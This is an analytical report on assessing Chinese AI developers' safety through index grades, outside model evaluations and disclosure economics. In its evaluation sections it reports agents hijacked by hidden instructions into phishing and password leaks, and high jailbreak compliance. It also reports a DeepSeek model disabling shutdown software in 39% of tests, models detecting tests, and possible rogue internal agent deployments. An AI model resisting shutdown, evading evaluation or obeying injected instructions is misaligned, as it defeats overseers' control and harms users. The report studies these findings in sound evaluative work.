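The reviewers praised Z.ai's incident response, its safeguards on models in internal use, and its openness relative to other Chinese companies. But Alibaba also earned credit, without answering the questionnaire. Reviewers found its benchmark performance stronger than they had expected and praised its disclosure of how its models misbehave. They also judged that it had properly addressed an incident, apparently the ROME case, in which an AI agent acted without permission. Publishing one research paper about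 a failure may have helped Alibaba about as much as completing the survey helped Z.ai.

Z.ai received an F for governance even though it answered the survey and had no reported case of retaliation. Alibaba received a higher grade, a D-, although reviewers cited documented retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. The published comments don't explain the difference. Reviewers may have had more to read about Alibaba, because its parent company is listed on the stock market and has to publish more about how it is run.

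### What silence cost

A company that doesn't answer the survey can lose points because reviewers have less evidence about its safety work, and because completing the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. The size of the second penalty varies because reviewers choose their own weights. If they weighted the ten indicators equally, the survey would count for a tenth of that domain, or a sixtieth of the total, and the difference between an A and an F on it would be about 0.07 points. That is seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, so Z.ai might have finished behind Alibaba if the institute had used its answers but given no credit for sending them.

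How much missing evidence lowers a company's score depends on what the company would have reported. Reviewers raised the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. If DeepSeek has such a team and had described it, its F in that domain might have become a D-. This would have added at most about 0.12 points to its total. With the credit for answering the questionnaire, its total might have reached 0.66, still well below Z.ai's.

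Not answering the questionnaire therefore explains only part of DeepSeek's low score. Its models also did significantly worse than most on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's cooperation. DeepSeek received a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, which accounts for roughly 0.17 points of the gap in overall scores.

DeepSeek's score is also out of date. It published a risk policy in December 2026, six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Meta and xAI, which have published frameworks, received a C- and a D in the frameworks domain. If reviewers gave DeepSeek a grade in that range and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise to between about 0.64 and 0.75. That could move it from an F to a D-, but it would remain behind Z.ai and Alibaba because the other domains make up five sixths of the total.

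### Three editions in a year

The scores have risen and fallen sharply. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition, Z.ai scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. Alibaba was not yet included. By winter, Z.ai had reached 1.12 and DeepSeek 1.02, but both fell in summer 2026.

DeepSeek's score almost tripled in about five months and then more than halved in seven. Its safety practice probably did not improve and deteriorate that quickly. DeepSeek got an F for both existential safety and frameworks in all three editions, so the changes in its score came from the other domains. Its grade for risk assessment went from F to D and back to F, and for information sharing from F to C- and then D-.

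Changes in the assessment probably explain some of this. The 2026 edition added two indicators on current harms, one for serious incidents and one for military use. Robert Trager, a specialist in international AI governance, joined the panel. The reviewers were also grading newer models, and may have expected more of their developers than they did in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment, even though they publish far more tests than any Chinese developer. This suggests the reviewers had become stricter in that domain.

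There is little evidence that answering the questionnaire protects a company's score. Five of the eight companies answered it for the winter edition (Fortune, 2025), which Cumming (2025) called a win for transparency in the institute's press release. xAI then stopped answering and fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but DeepSeek fell by slightly more, and Z.ai, which did answer, lost more than twice as many points as Alibaba. xAI also had serious problems that answering would not have fixed, such as reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

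For Chinese developers, the ranking of companies within one edition is more reliable than a change in one company's score between editions, though even the ranking means little when scores differ by a hundredth of a point. An assessor who wants to know whether DeepSeek has improved should look for changes in its grading sheets, such as a new test or a published policy, instead of comparing its scores.

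### How other assessors treat missing information

SaferAI publishes its own ratings, which it last updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It assesses how well companies' public safety frameworks identify risks, set measurable limits, reduce the risks and assign responsibility. Because the ratings rely on public documents, private assurances can't make up for a weak framework, and a company without a framework leaves almost nothing to analyse. DeepSeek's policy summary should now give SaferAI something to rate, but Z.ai's unpublished plan and emergency drills would still count for little.

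SaferAI's approach is easier to check, because readers can open the document and compare it with the rating, but it leaves out what a company does in practice.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index directly measures what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which people build other products. The latest edition considered here, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. It included DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, but not Z.ai. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), describes new indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models, and how companies monitor that use.

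According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the Stanford team wrote reports for the other six from what it could find. Those six included DeepSeek and Alibaba, but also Anthropic, which leads the AI Safety Index. Not submitting a report is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, and it isn't limited to Chinese developers.

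A missing fact is also easier to interpret in the Stanford index. If the researchers can't find out how much energy a company used to train its model, the company hasn't been transparent about energy, whatever the true figure is. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

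All four newcomers, including the two Chinese developers, scored in the bottom half, according to Stanford University (2025). The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had also changed the indicators and made several harder. Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish model weights, and their low rankings fit Stanford HAI's finding that publishing weights doesn't guarantee transparency. Someone who downloads a model can inspect its weights without learning what data it was trained on or which safety tests its developer ran.

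| Assessment | What it grades | What happens if a company doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practice, as far as the evidence shows it | Staff search public sources, reviewers interpret the gaps, and the failure to answer counts against the company |
| SaferAI's ratings | Public safety frameworks | Little changes, because the ratings rest on published documents |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about a company and its flagship model | The researchers write the company's report from public information |

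The three assessments draw on many of the same public documents, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's evidence directly, so poor results in all three would not be independent findings. If a company publishes very little, each assessor will find the same gap and record it differently.

### Objections to the grades

Chinese companies have some reason to complain that the standards are Western. Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators measure participation in specific schemes: the Seoul commitments, the European code of practice, a G7 reporting process, the institute's own survey, and a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. China isn't a member of the G7, and no indicator covers the domestic pledge that DeepSeek and Alibaba signed in December 2024.

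The institute's answer is the legal briefing and a panel that includes a leading Chinese specialist. The results also show no simple preference for Western companies. Mistral came last and xAI failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- on current harms, above Meta's D-.

The five indicators can also have only a limited effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighted all indicators equally and DeepSeek went from nothing to an A on these five, its total would rise by about 0.33 points to 0.80, still behind Z.ai and Alibaba. Western institutions may considerably affect the Information Sharing grade, but they can't explain why DeepSeek's overall score is so low.

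A more damaging problem is that the grades can reflect disclosure rather than safety. The institute's scale describes an F for risk assessment as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The files on DeepSeek and Alibaba show only that the institute found no published assessment. If the South China Morning Post's anonymous source was right about DeepSeek's internal evaluations, "No credible assessment" may be wrong for DeepSeek, even though the F fairly reflects what the company had disclosed.

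The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they reveal. It tried to choose indicators on which outsiders can see meaningful differences, and it left out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. This makes the comparison workable, but it doesn't solve the problem for a company whose entries are mostly blank. Such a company's grade is better read as a measure of what it has demonstrated than of what it does. The institute could make this clearer by marking every entry "yes", "no" or "unknown" and publishing the number of unknowns behind each grade.

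The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, is also an advocacy organisation. It says in its summary that the index is meant to put pressure on companies through their reputations. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the winter edition's poor results on a lack of regulation, Fortune reported. A company that opposes such regulation could reasonably ask whether the institute wants it to do well.

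To guard against this, the institute leaves the grading to outside experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publishes the evidence they used. Anyone who thinks it treated DeepSeek unfairly can look for a document the staff missed. But the institute still chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers all gave Z.ai about 0.88 or disagreed widely. Publishing the individual grades without names would show this with little loss of privacy for the reviewers.

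Finally, the institute can't verify what companies write in the survey, so a dishonest company could gain by ticking every box on a list. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. Z.ai claimed every element of emergency response on the institute's list, but outsiders have no evidence that the drill took place or that anyone would answer the emergency telephone at night.

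The institute's main safeguard against false answers is that it publishes them in full, so a former employee or a journalist can contradict them and a company that lies risks public embarrassment. Z.ai had little to gain from admitting that it had no framework and no independent testing, so those admissions deserve more confidence than its claims about emergency drills. It could support those claims by publishing the date of the last drill, the scenario, how long it took to restore the earlier model, and what went wrong.

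## Testing a company's models without its help

Outsiders can check how Z.ai's models behave, but the Future of Life Institute has to rely on the company's own account of its emergency drills. Since early 2025, government institutes in the United States and Britain, a Chinese state think tank, two Chinese safety organisations and several security companies have tested Chinese models, mostly without the developers' help.

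### What open weights allow

Outsiders can run downloaded weights on their own machines, where the developer can't watch the test, refuse it or ban the tester. The downloaded model also stays the same, so another team can repeat the test a year later, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time.

Testers who have a model's weights can run it without the filters that a hosted service adds, or retrain it to remove its refusals and see what it then does. They can also record what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research needs this access. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish few safety results, but outsiders working without the developer's help can examine their main models more thoroughly than those of Anthropic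 or OpenAI. They can't examine Alibaba's Qwen4-Max this way because its weights are private, and Chinese export controls could block access to some future models too.

A basic test costs very little. In early 2025, researchers at the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking DeepSeek's R1 with harmful prompts, and the model answered all of them. OpenAI's o1 answered 26% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Harder tests, such as whether a model can break into a company's network, require experts to build a simulated network.

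### Four choices that shape the result

An evaluator has to choose whether to test the downloaded weights, which an attacker would probably use, or the developer's hosted service, which ordinary customers use with the company's filters in place.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, downloads a model's weights and runs them on rented cloud servers. CAISI warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards. A wrong setting can also make a downloaded model look weaker than it is. CAISI therefore checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores and ran GLM-5.2 in the compressed format that Z.ai appears to use for its customers.

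The evaluator also chooses which risks to test. Cyberattacks dominate the published work, and they are relatively easy to score because attack code either works or doesn't. Biology is much harder to score. CAISI's biology test measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. A model that gave detailed but useless answers would therefore score as badly as one that gave real help.

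Evaluators also have to decide how hard to work at bringing out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. Small changes can matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a short prompt from Z.ai that only told the model how to lay out its answer. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models and believes that it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. An attacker with months to spare could probably get more out of these models than either institute did, so the institutes' capability scores are best read as minimums.

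The choice of comparison models can make the same result look good or bad. When CAISI tests safeguards, it runs the American models with the filters their customers encounter and the Chinese models without any. This fairly represents what users of each can get, but it doesn't show which company trained its model more carefully. An open-weight American model is a better comparison for that, and CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its first evaluation of DeepSeek.

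### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The table gives the main results of four evaluations, the last of which it ran jointly with UK AISI.

| Published | Model | Capability compared with American models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
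| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | No results |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well behind in cyber | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tested how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material the agent works on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

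To turn many scores into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then stretches the scale so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

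On this scale, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind.

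That figure averages gaps of very different sizes. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. On a set of hacking challenges, it scored 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference from CAISI's results comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek chose the ones in its technical report, while CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included two tests that aren't public. Similarly, GLM-5.2 came within about four points of Opus 4.6 on a well-known public benchmark for fixing software but trailed it by about 18 on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages. Z.ai may have trained the model on material resembling the public problems, or the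 model may be worse at rewriting programs than at fixing them.

GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese models in some of CAISI's tests of security and safeguards. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required developing an attack on browser software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

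CAISI's figures also help check Z.ai's. On ExploitBench, the source of those ten tasks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 in one report and about 24 in another. Z.ai later published 24.4 for the same model. This agreement makes Z.ai's score of 54.4 for the newer GLM-5.3 more believable, though it doesn't confirm it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. The July tests came too early to check that claim. If Z.ai's figures are right, anyone who relies on those tests now would underestimate its current model.

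The timing was better for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 with plans to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so Moonshot had four days in which it could still have delayed the release because of the findings. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The most serious outcome on this benchmark is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models because it rests on this one benchmark.

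### UK AISI's measure of the gap

UK AISI published its first public study of how far open models trail closed ones in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered likely to lead open models in cyber capability when they came out. The institute used two kinds of test:

- 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task.
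- Simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

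The institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro only on the short tasks. On the simulated network, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind, since it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking even when it came out. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

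Measuring the gap between models in months leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 44 with V4-Pro. UK AISI gave every model the same limit on how much text it could process, so its results may understate what someone with a fixed budget could do with the cheaper model.

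Within weeks, Kimi K3 again raised the best result among open models. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

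Real networks are harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers put there on purpose. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and other Chinese institutions built a benchmark, PACEbench, that includes real defences. AI Safety in China reported that none of the seven leading models the researchers tested in 2025 got past defences such as web application firewalls. Models have improved a good deal since, so that result may no longer hold.

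### CAICT and Concordia AI

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models in July 2025 to see how often they made mistakes and how easily people could misuse them. Nine were Alibaba's, four were Z.ai's and two were DeepSeek's, according to ChinAI. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

The detailed results were worse than the ratings suggest. AI Safety in China reported that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the models' outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards. Most of the results are anonymous, and nine of the 15 models are Qwen models, so the totals reflect Alibaba's models more than DeepSeek's.

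CAICT's 2026 round also included the safety of coding models, with tests in June and July. Companies choose whether to register, so those that expect a poor result can stay away. An assessor should therefore record which models a company entered as well as which passed.

CAICT's idea of safety is also wider than CAISI's in one respect and narrower in another. Working with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on politically or otherwise sensitive content, and classed this as a new security risk. But the report containing its coding results does not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAICT has observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks.

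Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is much closer in subject to the Western tests. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control for models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia AI gives each model a Risk Index and repeats the assessment at intervals so readers can follow the trend. In the platform's first report, in 2025, Concordia AI found that risks had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year.

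In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and later announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. Both findings appeared in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Part of the rise could come from harder tests or a different calculation in the new version. To rule this out, an assessor would need to compare old models' scores under both versions.

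### Fangcun's test of DeepSeek 4.1

Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 working as an agent, to see whether it goes beyond its instructions, evades oversight or improperly influences people. This is the October test in which a model disabled software meant to shut it down. The Global Times, a state newspaper, later interviewed Fangcun's leaders about an assessment of "DeepSeek's latest 4.1 version", and its summary of that assessment matches this test.

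When the model was warned only that a shutdown was coming, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%, The Straits Times reported. A business that deploys the model can therefore prevent most of this behavior by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. But many businesses won't know to add it, and 2% is still high for an agent that runs thousands of jobs a day. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

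Fangcun also found clear improvements over earlier V4 models, including in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Its tests ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version on 17 October. Fangcun could only use DeepSeek's public interface, so it presumably spent the first two weeks testing the older models it used for comparison.

Xiaojian Li, who runs Fangcun, told the Global Times that the test didn't mean his group had found problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models. This is a tactful statement about the country's best-known AI company. It may also be true, but confirming it would require running the same 34 evaluations on other companies' models.

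### Who pays the evaluators

All of these evaluators have interests of their own, most obviously the national institutes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre's tasks include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's scientists may have been scrupulous even though the secretary overseeing them wanted a particular result.

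| Evaluator | Who backs it | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | Support for American companies against Chinese ones |
| UK AISI | British government | Continued access to American companies' closed models |
| CAICT | Chinese industry ministry | A good reputation for the industry the ministry promotes |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek paid it for one assessment | More commissions from developers |
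| Fangcun AI | Unclear, but no money from DeepSeek for this test | More demand for independent testing |
| Cisco | Its own business | Sales of security products |

The entry for UK AISI is inferred from the joint test of Kimi K3, in which the two institutes used American closed models with their outer safeguards turned off. The public can't turn these safeguards off, so the institutes presumably needed the developers' cooperation. An institute that depends on this cooperation has a reason not to offend the companies that provide it.

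Independent evaluation is especially hard to fund in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* found that independent safety work there has almost no money, partly because charity rules make it hard to support independent organisations. This leaves the state to lead, alongside companies that try to make safety profitable. Li told the Global Times that a growing industry would need more third-party intermediaries, a reasonable view that also favours Fangcun's business. Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua University, as did the founders of Z.ai, a competitor of DeepSeek. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the test, but it is relevant to the group's independence.

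Concordia AI's position is the most delicate because it rates DeepSeek on its public platform and DeepSeek also paid it for the 2026 assessment of V4 Pro. The fee for that assessment was fixed, but Concordia AI still has an incentive to rate a customer favorably on the platform.

### Where the American, British and Chinese results agree

CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The two agencies are close partners and use the same evaluation software, so they could share some mistakes, but they used largely different tasks, which makes a fluke unlikely. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, averaged across five subjects, while UK AISI's estimate of five months covers only short hacking tasks, so the two figures don't conflict.

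Evaluators in the US, the UK and China found that the safeguards of Chinese open models did little to prevent help with cyberattacks. CAISI reported this weakness in DeepSeek's 2025 models and, for attack development, in GLM-5.2. UK AISI wrote that safeguards barely hindered its testing, and CAICT's figures on working attack code are consistent with this. This is the best-supported finding from the tests, and bias can't easily explain it, because CAICT has reason to make Chinese models look good and CAISI has reason to make them look bad.

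Evaluators also agree to some extent that safeguards are improving. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese models, Fangcun found DeepSeek 4.1 safer than its predecessors, and Concordia AI found general progress against misuse. The evidence on loss of control is more limited and comes almost entirely from Chinese evaluators. Concordia AI found stagnation across developers up to early 2026, while Fangcun found improvement at one developer that autumn, and they could both be right.

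The comparison partly measures the decision to publish weights, because the American models had filters that can't be enforced once a model's weights are public. A company that trained its model well and released it openly would do worse in such a test than one that put good filters around a poorly trained model. The results therefore can't establish that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones in general.

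### What outsiders can't test

An outsider can only test the models a company releases. DeepSeek may already be using a stronger model internally, and testing its released models would not reveal it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the kind of access an outsider needs to find out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

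Even a perfect test of GLM-5.3's weights couldn't show whether the findings also hold inside Z.ai, because that depends on which systems the company lets its agents use and who monitors those agents. The test also wouldn't show whether a thief could steal an unreleased model, or whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a launch.

Tests of a released model's weights can also mislead, because the hosted service may be safer. DeepSeek has said that it uses a separate control system to handle jailbreaks, which CAISI's copy of the weights didn't have. The 94% result therefore applies to people who run the model themselves and may overstate the risk to customers of DeepSeek's own service. Fangcun tested only the service, so its results may understate the risk from downloaded copies. Running the same requests through both would show how much protection the service adds, but CAISI,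 UK AISI and Fangcun each tested DeepSeek's models in only one of these ways.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result. Fangcun reported that V4.1 Flash-1017 often appeared to detect that it was being evaluated. If this made the model behave better, the rate at which it disables shutdown software in comparable real cases would be higher than the measured 39%. The real rate could also be lower, because a model that takes a scenario for an exercise may treat the shutdown software as part of a puzzle.

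Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning can partly check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can compare how often it misbehaves in runs where its reasoning mentions a test and in runs where it doesn't. If the two rates differ widely, the overall rate is a poor guide to normal use. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

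## Deciding what a company's silence shows

After reading the documents, grading the answers and testing the models, an assessor still lacks some information, mostly about what happens inside the company. Alibaba, for example, has not published the dangerous-capability tests for its latest flagship model. Economists have long studied the similar question of what a buyer should conclude when a seller says nothing about quality.

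### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can state it exactly, state it vaguely or say nothing. The seller cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

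Economists call this process unraveling when there are many sellers. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how the best seller discloses first, to stand out from the rest. The second best is then the best of the silent sellers, so it discloses too, and this continues until only the worst seller, which has nothing to gain by disclosing, stays silent. If AI developers behaved this way, the most careful would publish their tests first, and eventually only those with nothing to show would stay silent.

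Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and can reveal or withhold each one. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. The result holds only if the buyer can tell that something is missing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the unreported facts are no better than the weakest one reported.

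A model card resembles this second case. If a developer ran 20 comparable safety tests and reported five, readers should expect the other 15 results to be no better than the worst of the five. But readers rarely know how many tests the developer ran. A questionnaire helps because its questions are fixed in advance, so everyone can see which ones a company didn't answer.

### Where the argument fails for a Chinese developer

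Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling, and several of them are doubtful for a company like Alibaba or Z.ai.

One assumption is that disclosure does the seller no harm. When it does, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, and some respectable ones stay silent along with the worst. Publishing a test result takes little effort, but the consequences may harm the developer. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson reported that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad.

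Under such rules, a company could lose foreign customers if its model scored high on hacking tests, and a low score would help keep them. Silence about hacking would then suggest that the model is capable, not that the developer had been careless about testing it.

Buyers also have to care about quality, notice when information is missing and treat that as a bad sign, and often they don't. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants usually didn't disclose their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to, and that patients may keep believing their own hospital is above average. A software company choosing between free models probably looks at price and coding ability first. If few customers would leave over a missing biology test, a careful developer gains little by publishing one.

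The theory also assumes that sellers know their own quality. A developer that has never tested its model for help with biological weapons has no bad result to hide. Its silence is then a sign of poor safety practice, but not evidence about the model itself. Forcing such a company to publish every result could discourage it from testing. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to collect less information, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects.

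Grossman's seller can't lie because the buyer can open the box. Open weights come close to this, since anyone can rerun a test on them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor, tested GLM-5.3 and found its safeguards easy to bypass. Z.ai's silence therefore hides little about how that model behaves, but it may hide more about the company's internal practice. A developer's claim that it tested a model thoroughly before launch is more like that of Grossman's doctor who calls himself "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because a careless developer can make the same claim just as easily.

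Some sellers with good results also stay silent because they worry about the next result. Once a company has published a reassuring score, customers and journalists will ask for one with every new model, even if a later model does badly. Disclosure can also damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. Similarly, a Chinese developer that showed how much its open model helps hackers might hurt every company that relies on open weights, including itself.

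The AI Safety Index survey also gives reason not to read too much into silence. For July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists responses from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, but none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. Fortune reported that by December, Meta was the only American company that still hadn't responded. In 2026, Meta responded but xAI didn't. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in 2026, yet an assessor who took silence as a sign of the worst practice would have put it in the bottom group in July 2025 and taken it out five months later.

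### A worked inference from silence

How much silence should lower an assessor's estimate depends mainly on how often careful companies publish. As an example with invented figures, suppose an assessor believes, before looking for any publications, that 40 out of 100 AI developers test their models seriously. Suppose also that the other 60 never publish a result.

| | 90% of serious testers publish | 10% of serious testers publish |
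|---|---|---|
| Serious testers that publish | 36 | 4 |
| Serious testers that stay silent | 4 | 36 |
| Developers that don't test, all silent | 60 | 60 |
| All silent developers | 64 | 96 |
| Serious testers among the silent | 4 ÷ 64 = 6.25% | 36 ÷ 96 = 37.5% |

In the first case, silence cuts the estimate from 40% to about 6%. In the second, it falls only to about 38%. The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the initial estimate and r is the share of serious testers that publish, then

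P(serious | silent) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The numerator counts the serious testers that stay silent, and the denominator counts every silent developer.

Nobody knows r for Chinese companies. But SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 3.6% of releases, which limits how much silence about a single release can show. Suppose again that developers had seriously tested 40% of the releases, and that all the published results were for releases in that group. Out of 100 releases, 3.6 would have a published result. Of the remaining 96.4, developers would have seriously tested 36.4, or 37.8%. At that rate of publication, silence about a release can't lower the estimated chance that it was seriously tested by more than four percentage points, whatever the initial estimate.

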